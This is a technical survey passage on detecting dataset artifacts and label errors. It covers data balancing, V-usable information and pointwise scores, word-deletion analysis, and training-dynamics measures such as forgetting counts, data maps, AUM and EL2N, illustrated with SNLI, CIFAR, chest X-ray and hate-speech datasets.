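| Ordinary training, original SNLI | 90.45% | 80.34% |
| Ordinary training, original SNLI plus filtered new examples | 90.67% | 81.78% |
| Ordinary training, filtered SNLI plus filtered new examples | 88.08% | 82.82% |
| Product of experts, original SNLI | 90.25% | 82.92% |
| Product of experts, filtered SNLI plus filtered new examples | 87.65% | 84.48% |

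Filtering both the original and the new examples roughly halved the gap between the two test scores, from 10.1 to 5.3 points. The overall score fell by 2.4 points, as expected when a model relies less on cues that also work in the test set. However, product of experts achieved the same accuracy on the hard part with the original data, and its overall score barely fell.

The hard part of the evaluation data is a favourable test for z-filtering because it was defined using a hypothesis-only model, and the filter targets the predictions of a similar model. HANS, which tests reliance on word overlap, is less closely tied to the filter, although overlap was one of the filtered features. BERT's accuracy on HANS rose from 54.4% with the original MNLI to 67.7% with filtered MNLI and filtered new examples. Results varied considerably between runs, with standard deviations of 2.6 and 3.5 points respectively.

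Balancing may not account for all of these gains. The new training sets were much larger than the originals, and a stronger model had checked the generated examples. The gains were smaller for better models, averaging 2.30 points over five test sets for RoBERTa-base, 1.23 for RoBERTa-large and 1.13 for ALBERT-xxlarge.

### Equal prevalence in two hospitals

Balancing can fail even when there is only one known feature to balance. In *When More is Less*, Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained models to detect disease in chest X-rays from four public datasets, treating each dataset as a hospital. They compared training on one hospital with training on two, and measured worst-group accuracy, where the groups were X-rays with and without the disease from each of the two hospitals.

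Adding data from a second hospital reduced worst-group accuracy in 47 of 108 combinations of hospitals and diagnoses, probably because the models, like the pneumonia classifier that Geirhos and colleagues described, predicted disease partly from the hospital. An 8-by-8-pixel patch from the centre of a scan was enough to distinguish some pairs of hospitals almost perfectly.

Compton and colleagues equalised the prevalence of each disease between hospitals by removing healthy scans from the hospital where it was rarer. This worked better than combining the hospitals without balancing in 45 of the 47 combinations where adding the second hospital had done harm, but it was also better than using one hospital alone in only 33 of those 45. Balancing made the result worse in 26 of the 61 combinations where adding the second hospital had not done harm.

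Losing data explains some of the failures. Pneumonia appears in 6.8% of the scans from one hospital and 1.3% of those from another, so equalising the rates means discarding about four-fifths of the second hospital's scans. When Compton and colleagues held training set size constant, worst-group accuracy fell in 16% of tasks, down from 27%.

The remaining failures may occur because disease and hospital can still be related among scans that look alike, even though balancing makes them independent across the whole dataset. Suppose either a disease or an old scanner can produce a hazy patch. In a scan with such a patch, signs of a modern scanner make the disease more likely, even if the disease is equally common at both hospitals. A model can therefore still benefit from identifying the hospital. Compton and colleagues cite theoretical work showing that balancing can fail in this way when the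 image does not identify the hospital with certainty. Balancing failed most often for atelectasis (a partly collapsed lung), and the hospital was harder to identify from the model's internal representation for that task than for other tasks (93% compared with 99%).

Most of the models also performed poorly. Median worst-group accuracy was 16% for pneumonia and 36% for an enlarged heart, so many of these comparisons are between models too inaccurate to use.

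Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues (2024) treat the problem more generally in *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness*. They find that balancing often does not selectively remove the unwanted dependency from the causal graph, a diagram of which variables influence which. Balancing can even interfere with regularisation, techniques that discourage a model from fitting the training data too closely.

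### Tests with newer models

Most of the language experiments above used models from 2018 to 2020. In *Information Gain-Guided Causal Intervention for Autonomous Debiasing Large Language Models*, Sun, Ding and colleagues (2025) tested balancing on Llama 3.1-8B and Gemma 2-9B, two open-weight language models from 2024.

The researchers first fine-tuned Llama on a mixture of tasks and automatically identified features it relied on. For each feature, they calculated the fewest examples that would have to change for the feature to appear about equally often with every answer. Llama then rewrote those examples without changing their labels. For instance, it could turn "remembering" into "cannot forget" in a favourable review, which adds a negation but keeps the sentiment. If a rewrite failed a check three times, they gave up on that example.

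These edits can balance a feature without changing any labels because Sun and colleagues choose which examples to edit according to their labels. This deliberately breaks the independence assumption behind the proposition about changing half the labels, so that proposition doesn't apply here.

The table gives the mean accuracy over three runs. The training mixture included MNLI and Quora but not the other three datasets. PAWS is a set of sentence pairs designed to expose models that rely on word overlap to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing.

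| Test set | Llama, original data | Llama, rewritten data | Gemma, original data | Gemma, rewritten data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 84.3% | 83.8% | 76.2% | 75.7% |
| SNLI | 71.2% | 75.2% | 63.6% | 65.8% |
| HANS | 69.4% | 72.3% | 65.5% | 67.0% |
| Quora | 86.3% | 85.7% | 87.0% | 86.5% |
| PAWS | 62.2% | 65.3% | 57.1% | 60.5% |

Both models lost about half a point on the datasets they were trained on and gained 1.5 to 4 points on the others. Gemma benefited from examples that Llama had rewritten, so the gains were not specific to the model that did the rewriting. Accuracy on sentiment and question answering changed by at most 0.4 points. Llama was still more than 11 points less accurate on HANS than on MNLI, so much of the problem probably remained, although the unfamiliar grammar in HANS may explain part of the gap.

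Researchers have also balanced the data used to train reward models, which score a chatbot's answers by how much people are likely to prefer them. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) describes features, such as length and jargon, that correlated with human preferences in the training data. To counter this, the researchers added comparisons in which the rejected answer had the feature. This reduced the reward models' miscalibration against human judgements by 22.8% for vagueness and 17.1% for jargon, but only 3.4% for length.

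Balancing one attribute of an image dataset can leave related attributes unbalanced. In CelebA, blond hair is correlated with hair length and waviness as well as with gender. *DDB* (2025) balances length and waviness by adding generated images, including images of people with short, straight blond hair. Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, select existing examples instead. They report better results than leading debiasing methods with as little as 10% of the training data, and warn that many scores used to select examples depend largely on spurious features.

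Builders of test-only benchmarks can filter more freely because no model has to learn from the remaining data. *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (2025) proposes removing the questions whose answers are easiest to predict without the image, in batches. It recalculates the predictability scores after each batch because removing some questions changes how predictable the others are and can create new artifacts. *SEA-NLI* (2026), an inference dataset about Southeast Asian cultures, checked for artifacts that remained after filtering by testing a rule that chose the label from word overlap alone. The rule scored 54.09% on the normal version but only 39.66% on the hard version. Guessing among three equally common labels would score 33.3%.

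## Information that a given model can use

Significance tests and balancing both start from a list of candidate features, so they can miss cues that nobody listed. The words most closely tied to a label in SNLI are rare, yet the hypothesis-only classifier of Gururangan and colleagues labeled about two-thirds of examples correctly. It must have combined many weak cues spread over the sentence, which counting single words misses.

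A more general approach is to measure how much the whole input reveals about the label. Counting how often each input occurs with each label doesn't work, because almost every sentence pair occurs only once and would appear to predict its label perfectly. Mutual information, the standard theoretical measure, ignores limits on computing power. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this problem with encryption. An encrypted film review has the same mutual information with its sentiment as the original text, since someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt it, but an ordinary text classifier couldn't predict the sentiment from it.

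### V-usable information

Xu and colleagues replaced mutual information with a measure that depends on who is trying to make the prediction. They start from a set of models, V, called a predictive family. One example is the set of all models that fine-tuning BERT could produce. V-usable information is the drop in the family's lowest possible prediction loss when its models have access to the input:

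H_V(Y) = lowest average of −log₂ f[null](y) over all models f in V

H_V(Y | X) = lowest average of −log₂ f[x](y) over all models f in V

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

Here f[x](y) is the probability that model f gives to the correct label y after receiving input x, and "null" is an empty input. The model family V must include models that ignore their input, so access to the input cannot raise the lowest achievable loss. If V contains every possible function, V-usable information equals ordinary mutual information.

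Processing an input can increase the information about the label that a given model can use, even though it can't increase the mutual information between the input and the label. For example, decrypting a review adds no information in principle, but it lets a text classifier predict the sentiment.

Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2022), in *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*, applied this measure to benchmarks. They fine-tune one copy of a model, g′, on the inputs and labels, and another copy, g, on the same labels with empty inputs. They then compare the two on held-out examples. For a single example, the difference is its pointwise V-information (PVI):

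PVI(x → y) = −log₂ g[null](y) + log₂ g′[x](y)

Suppose there are three equally common labels, so g gives each one a probability of 1/3 and has a loss of 1.585 bits. If g′ gives the correct label a probability of 0.9, its loss is 0.152 bits and the PVI is 1.43 bits. If g′ gives it only 0.1, the PVI is −1.74 bits, meaning that the input lowered the probability of the correct label. The average PVI over the held-out set is the estimate of V-usable information.

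PVI resembles the PMI between the whole input and its label, with the models' probabilities in place of the true ones. A prediction can be correct even when its PVI is negative. If 70% of examples have a certain label and g′ gives that label a probability of 60% for one of them, the PVI is −0.22 bits, even though g′ still predicts the correct label.

Very low PVI values can expose labelling errors. One SNLI pair has a premise about a woman laughing and the hypothesis "The woman is not laughing", but its label is "entailment". Its PVI for BERT was −7.9 bits, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.14% for the recorded label.

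### Measuring one part of the input

To find out what makes a dataset easy, Ethayarajh and colleagues removed or scrambled parts of the input and trained a new model on each version. The table shows BERT's average PVI on SNLI, in bits.

| Label | Both sentences | Both, words shuffled | Hypothesis only | Premise only | Words in both sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 1.188 | 1.130 | 0.573 | 0.032 | 0.415 |
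| Neutral | 1.064 | 0.984 | 0.553 | −0.016 | 0.177 |
| Contradiction | 1.309 | 1.224 | 0.585 | −0.016 | 0.298 |

The premise alone provides no usable information, which is expected because workers wrote one hypothesis per label for every caption. The hypothesis alone provides almost half of the usable information. The method's main advantage over a word count is that nobody has to specify which words or habits are responsible.

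Shuffling the words within each sentence removed only about 6% of the usable information, averaged over the three labels. The model could still compare the words of the premise with those of the hypothesis, so this result doesn't mean that single words determine the label. The model may also have recovered much of the original order, which is easy for short captions.

The shared words were most useful for entailment. But this version of the input replaced the other words with mask symbols, and the number of masks shows roughly how long each sentence was. Length correlates with the label in SNLI, so some of the information in the last column may come from length rather than overlap.

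Ethayarajh and colleagues also tested DWMW17, a collection of tweets labelled as hate speech, offensive language or neither. The full text contained 0.724 bits of BERT-usable information. After they removed everything except 50 hand-picked, potentially offensive words, 0.490 bits (68%) remained. A model could therefore do well on this dataset largely by matching those words, and a good score would be weak evidence that it can detect hate speech without them.

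### Deleting one word at a time

Training a new model for each part of the input is practical for five versions of SNLI but not for a vocabulary of 28,000 words. For single words, Ethayarajh and colleagues therefore reuse the model they have already trained:

1. Choose a label and a word, and collect the held-out examples that have both.
2. Delete the word from each example and run the trained model g′ on what remains.
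3. Calculate the average rise in loss, −log₂ g′[x without the word](y) + log₂ g′[x](y).
4. Repeat for every word, then rank the words for each label.

The null model's loss is the same before and after the deletion, so the score is simply the average drop in PVI.

In SNLI, "Nobody" ranked first for contradiction, with a score of 7.26 bits, followed by "not" and "no". "Cat" was tenth. This ranking agrees well with the PMI lists. The entailment ranking differs greatly from PMI's. It starts with "nap", "bald" and "crying", and its top ten contains none of the five words that smoothed PMI ranked highest, which included "outdoors" and "animal".

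The two methods differ because deletion measures how much a prediction depends on a word in its context. "Not", "crying" and "sleeping" were in the top ten for both entailment and contradiction. Removing "not" can change the meaning of a sentence whatever its label, so "not" would score highly even for a model that interpreted the sentence correctly. In this respect, the score is closer to the probability of necessity that Joshi and colleagues estimated than to a correlation.

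The size of the score for "Nobody" supports this interpretation. If deleting the word had only removed evidence, the model could have returned to a probability of about 1/3 for contradiction, raising the loss by at most 1.585 bits. The observed rise of 7.26 bits means that the geometric mean of the probability fell to 0.65% or less, so the remaining words must have strongly favored another label. For example, deleting "Nobody" from "Nobody is in the street" leaves "is in the street", which a premise about a crowded street supports.

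### Grammaticality and hate speech

The Corpus of Linguistic Acceptability (CoLA) consists of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. The highest scores for ungrammatical sentences were 2.74 bits for "book", 2.66 for "is" and 2.31 for "was", and "of" and "to" scored slightly lower. For grammatical sentences, the highest score was only 0.27 bits, for "will", and most of the top ten scores were negative. Ethayarajh and colleagues conclude that auxiliary verbs and prepositions are artifacts of ungrammatical sentences, while grammatical sentences have no strong indicators.

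This conclusion is open to doubt. Deleting "is" from a grammatical sentence usually makes it ungrammatical, so the loss for the original label should rise sharply. Deleting a word from an ungrammatical sentence sometimes repairs it ("Sue gave to Bill a book" without "to"), but usually leaves it ungrammatical. The published scores show the opposite pattern. Deleting "the" from grammatical sentences even made the model more confident that they were grammatical. The results would make more sense if the two columns had been switched, though the lists alone aren't enough to confirm this. Either way, deletion changes the property that CoLA's labels describe, so it is a poor way to look for artifacts in that dataset.

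In DWMW17, the top ten words for hate speech were mostly racist and homophobic slurs, with scores of about 3.0 to 3.8 bits. The list for offensive language included ableist slurs, sexual slurs, and variants of a racial slur that Black speakers often use among themselves. Ethayarajh and colleagues take this as a sign that the labels may be biased against African-American English, consistent with earlier research on such datasets. Word counts could have revealed the same correlation, but the deletion scores also show that BERT's predictions changed when those words were removed.

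Another weakness of an average is that, unlike a z-statistic, it doesn't account for sample size. In the list for tweets with neither label, "lame" scored 4.43 bits and the next word, "clothes", only 0.65. The top five also included what appears to be a username. Such entries may come from a handful of tweets. Requiring a minimum number of examples or reporting a confidence interval would help.

### When two words carry the same cue

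Suppose that "asleep" and "sleeping" always occur together in a dataset with three equally common labels, and that 90% of the examples containing them are contradictions. Each word has a PMI of log₂(0.9 × 3), or 1.43 bits, with contradiction. Suppose also that a model gives contradiction a probability of 90% whenever either word is present. Deleting only one word doesn't change the prediction, because the other remains, so each word gets a deletion score of zero. Deleting both lowers the probability to 1/3, which raises the loss on a contradiction example by 1.43 bits.

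If "asleep" and "sleeping" never occur in the same example, each scores 1.43 bits on both PMI and deletion. If they always occur together but the model has learned to use only "asleep", deletion gives "asleep" 1.43 bits and "sleeping" zero. PMI is the same in all of these cases because the label proportions are the same. PMI is better for listing every word that might give away the label. Deletion can show which word a particular model depends on, but a score of zero doesn't show that a word is harmless.

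Conditional V-information, from *Conditional probing* (2021), addresses the overlap between features directly. It measures how much usable information X adds to a set of features B that the model already has:

I_V(X → Y | B) = H_V(Y | B) − H_V(Y | B and X)

Ethayarajh and colleagues used this measure to check whether offensive words in DWMW17 predict the label only because they make a tweet negative. They used an automatic classifier to label each tweet's sentiment as positive, neutral or negative. Even when the sentiment was known, the words still added 0.482 bits of usable information about the label, almost all of their original 0.490.

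*Data Checklist* (Zhang, Behzad and colleagues, 2024) turns such comparisons into ten tests for datasets. A feature is "applicable" if it contains usable information by itself, and "necessary" if it adds usable information to the rest of the input. In the example where the two words always occur together, each is applicable but neither is necessary. A feature is "sufficient" if the full input adds no usable information to it. Each test requires trained models, so the tests are better suited to checking a few suspected features than a whole vocabulary.

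The tests also need a threshold, which Zhang and colleagues usually set at 0.01 bits. DWMW17 passes the insufficiency test for offensive words at this threshold but fails it at 0.1 bits. Zhang and colleagues consider the higher threshold reasonable for someone who wants to ensure that no single feature dominates.

### How much the result depends on the model

For DWMW17, Zhang and colleagues used DistilGPT2, a small text generator, instead of BERT. They found 0.649 bits of usable information in the full text and 0.563 bits in a set of offensive words. The offensive words therefore held 87% of the total, compared with 68% for BERT. The two studies may have used different word lists, so the change of model may not explain the whole difference. For SNLI, overlapping words held about 30% of the usable information with T5, another pretrained model, and about 25% with BERT. The shares are safer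 to compare than the bits, because Zhang and colleagues had the model generate the label as text and averaged the loss over the label's tokens.

The PVI values of individual examples are fairly stable in SNLI. Ethayarajh and colleagues found correlations above 0.80 between the values from four models from 2018 and 2019. The correlations were only 0.40 to 0.65 in CoLA, which contains less usable information and therefore gives noisier estimates. Training BERT on SNLI with different random seeds gave correlations of at least 0.877.

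The estimate also depends on how long the model is trained. After ten passes through SNLI, the estimated usable information had fallen to its lowest level for all four models, although accuracy was only slightly below its peak. The models had overfitted, giving lower probabilities to many correct labels that they still ranked first. The definition of usable information requires the best model in the family, but Frey and Ethayarajh (2026) acknowledge in *Mecha-nudges for Machines* that training a large language model is not guaranteed to find it.

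Deleting a word also makes the result harder to interpret, because the model was trained on complete sentences. Loss can rise because the word is missing or because the remaining text is unnatural. Deleting other words from the same examples could help estimate the second effect. Replacing the word with a plausible alternative would keep the text natural, but the replacement might introduce a cue of its own.

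### Uses in 2025 and 2026

Much recent work with PVI concerns difficulty rather than artifacts. *Understanding Dataset Difficulty* had already found that PVI closely follows the average confidence in a data map, which records a model's predictions during training. *Quality over Quantity* (2025) uses PVI to choose examples for smaller training sets. *The Gray Area* (2026) uses it to estimate how hard it is to predict moderators' decisions about Reddit comments, and saves a training run by replacing the null model with the label frequencies in the training data.

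Frey and Ethayarajh applied the measure to more than six million product listings on Etsy. They asked GPT-5-mini to make decisions about the listings and measured how well Llama-3.1-8B could predict those decisions from the text. Usable information was 0.143 bits higher in listings created after ChatGPT's release. The same comparison could show whether successive versions of a benchmark have become easier for a given model.

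Fine-tuning two copies is often impractical for the largest models. *Measuring Pointwise V-Usable Information In-Context-ly* (2023) instead uses two prompts, one with a few labeled examples and the other with the same labels but empty inputs. The result then depends on the prompt as well as the model.

For benchmarks that combine images and text, researchers have used a related method, partial information decomposition, to separate information that either source could provide, information unique to one source, and information available only from the two together. Xiu et al. (2026), in *A Comprehensive Information-Decomposition Analysis of Large Vision-Language Models*, found that some tasks depend mainly on combining the sources and others mainly on knowledge in the language model. *Towards Understanding Modality Interaction in Multimodal Language Models via Partial Information Decomposition*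 (2026) reports a similar division for 20 models on six benchmarks. A large contribution from the text alone is a warning comparable to a high hypothesis-only score, though some questions may legitimately test knowledge that isn't in the image.

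## Signals recorded while a model learns each example

V-usable information measures what models can predict after training. During training, a network usually goes through the training set several times, and each pass, called an epoch, yields a new prediction for every example. Researchers use this record of predictions, known as training dynamics, to separate the examples a model learns right away from those it learns slowly, unsteadily or never. A cue like "nobody" should make an example easy to learn, so the record might help researchers find cues they haven't thought to list, although it identifies only examples, not the features they share.

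### Four measures

In *An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting during Deep Neural Network Learning*, Toneva, Sordoni and colleagues (2018) counted "forgetting events", in which a model misclassifies an example that it previously classified correctly. Checking the whole dataset after every training batch would take too long, so they checked each example only when it appeared in the current batch, which makes their count a lower bound. They call an example "unforgettable" if the model learns it at some point and never misclassifies it afterwards. When ranking examples, they treat those the model never learns as forgotten infinitely often.

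Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues (2020), in *Dataset Cartography*, use the probability that the model gives to the recorded label. If pₑ is that probability after epoch e, and there are E epochs, then

confidence = (1/E) × Σ pₑ

variability = √( (1/E) × Σ (pₑ − confidence)² )

Confidence is the mean probability the model assigns to an example's recorded label across training epochs, and variability is the standard deviation of that probability. Plotting one against the other gives a data map with three main regions. Easy-to-learn examples have high confidence and low variability, hard-to-learn examples have low values of both, and ambiguous examples have high variability. Swayamdipta and colleagues also use correctness, the proportion of epochs in which the model predicts the recorded label.

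The area under the margin (AUM) uses logits, the raw scores that a network converts into probabilities. Pleiss, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Mislabeled Data using the Area Under the Margin Ranking*, define it as

AUM = (1/E) × Σ (logit of the recorded label − largest other logit)

with both logits taken at epoch e. The margin is positive when the model predicts the recorded label and negative when it predicts another. Averaging matters because the margins of a correctly labelled and a mislabelled image can cross several times during training, while their running averages separate after a few epochs.

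Paul, Ganguli and Dziugaite (2021), in *Deep Learning on a Data Diet*, look at a single early point in training instead, and average over several runs. Their EL2N score is the length of the error vector:

EL2N = average over runs of √( Σ (pₖ − yₖ)² )

Here pₖ is the predicted probability of label k, and yₖ is 1 for the recorded label and 0 for the others. The score is based on how much one example affects what a model learns about the rest. Paul and colleagues show that removing an example from a training step changes the rate at which any other example's loss falls by at most a constant times the length of the removed example's gradient (the direction and size of its contribution to the change in the model's parameters). An example with a small gradient can therefore have only a small influence. A large gradient doesn't guarantee a large influence, because large gradients can cancel out.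 Under some simplifying assumptions, the length of the gradient is proportional to the length of the error vector, which takes much less computation.

### Three examples over five epochs

Suppose a model chooses between two labels and gives the recorded label of three examples these probabilities after each epoch:

| | Easy | Ambiguous | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilities | 0.90, 0.95, 0.97, 0.98, 0.98 | 0.2, 0.7, 0.3, 0.8, 0.4 | 0.04, 0.05, 0.05, 0.06, 0.05 |
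| Confidence | 0.96 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Variability | 0.03 | 0.23 | 0.01 |
| Correctness | 5/5 | 2/5 | 0/5 |
| Forgetting events | 0 | 2 | 0 (ranked as infinite) |
| AUM | 3.28 | −0.08 | −2.95 |
| EL2N after epoch 2, one run | 0.07 | 0.42 | 1.34 |

With two labels, a prediction is correct when p, the probability the model assigns to the example's label, is above 0.5, so the model forgets the ambiguous example twice, after epochs 2 and 4. The margin is ln(p/(1 − p)), and EL2N is √2 × (1 − p).

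Toneva and colleagues need a special rule for the hard example because the model never learns it and so never forgets it. Without the rule, it would have the same raw count as the easy example. The ambiguous example shows why Paul and colleagues average over ten runs. Its EL2N score is 1.13 after the first epoch, 0.42 after the second and 0.99 after the third, so a single reading is unreliable.

Fine-tuning a language model often takes only five or six epochs, which makes forgetting a coarse measure. An example can be forgotten at most twice in five epochs and three times in six. Toneva and colleagues trained for 200 epochs on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, so their forgetting counts could separate examples into many more levels of difficulty.

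### Training on part of the data

Toneva and colleagues found that 31.3% of CIFAR-10's training images were unforgettable in all five of their training runs. For MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the figure was 91.7%. The number of forgetting events per image had an average correlation of 0.89 between runs with different random seeds, so the ranking of images depends mostly on the data rather than chance.

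They then removed images from CIFAR-10, starting with those the model forgot least, and retrained from scratch. Removing 30% of the training set left test accuracy about the same, and removing 35% lowered it by less than 0.2 percentage points. Accuracy fell quickly when they removed images at random. Paul and colleagues used EL2N scores from early in training to discard half of CIFAR-10 without losing accuracy, or a quarter of CIFAR-100, a harder version with 100 classes.

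The original version of *Deep Learning on a Data Diet* also reported that gradient lengths measured before any training could identify the important images. That result came from a software bug, which Kirsch identified in *Does "Deep Learning on a Data Diet" reproduce?* (2023). The rest of the paper held up, and the corrected version reports that scores from before training don't work well.

These experiments show that many easy images are redundant, but they do not show whether those images contain artifacts, because the test images come from the same source as the training images.

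Swayamdipta and colleagues came closer to testing for artifacts because they also used test sets from other sources. They trained RoBERTa-large on a third of each dataset, chosen in different ways. For WinoGrande, which asks which of two people or things a sentence refers to, they also tested on the older Winograd Schema Challenge (WSC). For SNLI they added NLI Diagnostics, a set of handcrafted sentence pairs, and for QNLI they added Adversarial SQuAD, in which researchers inserted distracting sentences into the passages. The table gives accuracy in percent.

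| Training data | WinoGrande | WSC | SNLI | NLI Diagnostics | QNLI | Adversarial SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 79.7 | 86.0 | 92.0 | 61.8 | 93.7 | 81.7 |
| Random third | 73.3 | 85.6 | 91.3 | 60.4 | 92.7 | 78.3 |
| Hardest third | 77.9 | 87.2 | 91.8 | 62.0 | 93.3 | 83.3 |
| Most ambiguous third | 78.7 | 87.6 | 92.2 | 63.5 | 93.8 | 83.9 |

Models trained on the most ambiguous third of the examples did better on every outside test than models trained on the full dataset. Models trained on the highest-confidence third did worse than those trained on a random third, scoring 69.4% on WinoGrande and 83.9% on WSC.

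Some of the gains are small. The 1.6-point gain on WSC is about seven of its 424 test examples. The figures for SNLI and NLI Diagnostics are the best of three runs rather than the average. The result for Adversarial SQuAD is more convincing, since that test set has 5,324 examples and includes distracting sentences designed to produce wrong answers from models that only match words in the question.

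Easy examples can still help a model learn. When Swayamdipta and colleagues trained a model on only the most ambiguous 17% of WinoGrande, it did no better than chance, even after several restarts. After they replaced a tenth of those examples with easy ones, training succeeded, and the model was more accurate on WinoGrande than one trained on a random subset of the same size. Replacing too many made the results worse again.

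### Detecting wrong labels

Low confidence can also mean that the label is wrong. When Toneva and colleagues randomly changed 20% of CIFAR-10's labels, the images with changed labels were forgotten most often, and none was unforgettable.

Pleiss and colleagues explain this as a conflict between memorising and generalising. If a photograph of a bird is labelled "dog", training on it pushes the network towards predicting "dog", while training on all the other bird photographs pushes it towards "bird". The margin stays negative until the network memorises the mislabelled photograph.

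A ranking by AUM still needs a cutoff, and the right one varies between datasets. With 40% of labels changed, most CIFAR-10 images with negative values are mislabelled, but up to 40% of CIFAR-100's correctly labelled images also have negative values. Pleiss and colleagues find the cutoff by adding a class that doesn't exist:

1. In a dataset with N examples and c classes, choose N/(c + 1) examples at random and give them all a new label, c + 1.
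2. Train the network until shortly before it would begin to memorise difficult examples, recording every margin.
3. Find the 99th percentile of AUM among the examples with the invented label.
4. Flag every other example whose AUM is no higher.
5. Repeat with a different random selection, to check the examples that had the invented label the first time.

The network can learn the invented label only by memorising, so these examples behave like mislabelled ones. With 40% of CIFAR-10's labels changed at random, removing the flagged images reduced the test error from 43.3% to 12.5%, compared with 9.7% when training on only the correctly labelled images. The method also helped with natural errors in WebVision50, a collection of images labelled by search query. It flagged 17.8% of the images, and removing them lowered the error from 21.4% to 19.8%. In ImageNet, which has more carefully checked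 labels, it flagged 2.7% of the images, and removing them raised the error slightly, from 24.2% to 24.4%.

Swayamdipta and colleagues changed the labels of 1% of WinoGrande's examples, retrained the model, and fitted a simple classifier that used confidence alone to find the changed labels. It made no mistakes on a balanced test set, whereas a classifier that used variability did much worse. The test was favourable to confidence because they relabelled only easy examples, whose confidence could fall the most.

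The researchers then applied classifiers of this kind to the original labels, and the one for SNLI flagged about 15,000 training pairs. Two of the researchers relabelled a sample without seeing the original labels. They judged 76% of the flagged pairs in it to be mislabelled or ambiguous, compared with 4% of the others. For example, one flagged pair has a premise about pedestrians walking down a street, the hypothesis "The pedestrians are outside" and the label "contradiction".

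A low score can have several causes even when the problem lies in the annotation. Klie, Webber and Gurevych (2022), in *Annotation Error Detection*, distinguish incorrect labels from inconsistent ones, where annotators resolved the same ambiguity differently in similar examples. In "They were visiting relatives", for example, "visiting" can be a verb or an adjective, and neither label would be wrong. Swayamdipta and colleagues found that confidence in SNLI was strongly related to how often human annotators agreed, so it partly reflects how clear an example is to people. Variability added little information about agreement once confidence was known.

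Systematic errors are harder to detect than random ones. Pleiss and colleagues tested this by changing each wrong label to the next class in order, so that a mislabelled bird, for example, was always labelled "dog". When 40% of labels were wrong, removing the flagged images reduced the error on CIFAR-10 only from 43.7% to 41.3%. The network was trained on so many birds labelled "dog" that it gave "dog" a substantial probability for every bird, which raised the margins of the wrong labels above the cutoff.

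The same problem could hide an artifact introduced by annotators. If annotators usually marked tweets as offensive because of a harmless dialect word, a model would learn that pattern easily and assign high confidence to those wrong labels. The few correctly labelled tweets with the word would look like errors.

### Easy, hard and ambiguous examples as evidence of cues

An example is shortcut-aligned if following a cue gives the right label, and shortcut-conflicting if following it gives a wrong one. In Waterbirds, a waterbird on water is shortcut-aligned and a waterbird on land is shortcut-conflicting. For a model that relies on the background, the first should be easy to learn and the second hard.

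Easy examples are not necessarily shortcut-aligned. Toneva and colleagues describe the unforgettable images in CIFAR-10 as having obvious class attributes, such as a plane on a clear sky. A network might learn such an image early because the plane is easy to see, or because planes often appear against the sky and most other classes don't. The count of forgetting events would be zero in both cases.

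Hard examples are just as difficult to interpret. They may be mislabelled, belong to a rare type, or conflict with a cue, and removing them to clean the data can make an artifact worse. A model that relied on "nobody" to predict contradiction would give low confidence to the labels of the 13 SNLI pairs that contain the word but have another label. Deleting those pairs would make "nobody" a perfect indicator of contradiction. In the Waterbirds training set, the 56 waterbirds on land make up 1.2% of the examples, so deleting the lowest-scoring 2% could remove all of them.

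If 76% of the 15,000 flagged SNLI pairs are mislabelled or ambiguous, the other 3,600 or so have correct labels. Some of these could be the pairs that would most help a model stop relying on a cue, so checking flagged examples by hand is much safer than deleting them automatically.

Gardner and colleagues provide the most direct evidence that training dynamics are related to label-correlated words. They took the ambiguous part of SNLI, dropped pairs until the three labels were equally common, and repeated their z-test for every word. This subset had far fewer significant words than the random 24% sample of SNLI mentioned earlier, which also has about 132,000 pairs. The reduction affected both common words with slight skews and rare words with strong ones.

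The random sample controls for the size of the dataset, but not for the number of pairs that contain a given word. A random sample of that size would include "nobody" about 570 times. If the ambiguous pairs included it only ten times, it would no longer be significant, even if all ten were contradictions. Gardner and colleagues present the comparison as scatter plots, without a count of significant words, so it is hard to tell how much of the reduction comes from words becoming more balanced across labels and how much from words becoming rarer.

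Either explanation would mean that selecting ambiguous pairs leaves out many of the pairs in which a word goes with its usual label. This would be expected if RoBERTa used those words, since it would classify such pairs confidently from the start. But it doesn't show that most easy pairs contain an artifact. Ambiguous pairs can also have questionable labels. One has the premise "A mom is feeding two babies" and a hypothesis that she is giving her children carrots. It is labeled "contradiction", but Swayamdipta and colleagues consider "neutral" correct.

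*Increasing Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Forgettable Examples* (Yaghoobzadeh, Mehri and colleagues, 2019) uses forgetting to find "minority examples", which go against the correlations in most of the data. The set includes examples that a model forgot at least once and those it never learned. Fine-tuning on this set made two pretrained language models, BERT and XLNet, more accurate on three challenging test sets. Larger versions were more accurate to begin with but still improved.

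Their result suggests that the forgettable set contains enough shortcut-conflicting examples to be useful, despite any mislabelled ones. It doesn't identify the cues. Better accuracy on a hard test set could also come from extra training on examples that are hard for other reasons.

A dataset builder can get more specific evidence by combining the two kinds of method. For a word with a significant z-statistic, the builder can compare the model's confidence on examples where the word appears with its usual label to its confidence on the other examples containing the word. If the model becomes highly confident on the first group in the first epoch but takes much longer on the second, it probably uses the word. The comparison is most informative early in training, before the model has memorised the exceptions. As with Serrano and colleagues' permutation test, a weakness is that the second group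 may contain more mislabelled or unusual examples.

### Cues that a network learns first

Theoretical work supports examining a model's output early in training. Neural networks tend to learn simple solutions first. In *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias*, Yang and Dziugaite (2023) build on this tendency to prove that the model's early output can separate examples with a spurious feature from the others. If the feature also has little noise relative to its strength, it almost entirely determines the output for most examples.

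In Waterbirds, this would mean that a network first sorts images by background. Early in training, it would label most waterbirds on water correctly and the 56 on land incorrectly, so its output would split the waterbirds into two groups even if no one had labelled the backgrounds. Yang and Dziugaite's method, SPARE, finds such groups and then changes how often the network trains on each. They report worst-group accuracy up to 21.1% higher than the best earlier methods, with up to 12 times less computing time.

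The proof describes what happens when a simple spurious feature exists. It doesn't rule out other reasons for an early split, since the real feature can also be simple for some examples and not for others. A swimming duck with its whole body visible may be easier to recognise than one half hidden by reeds, whatever the background.

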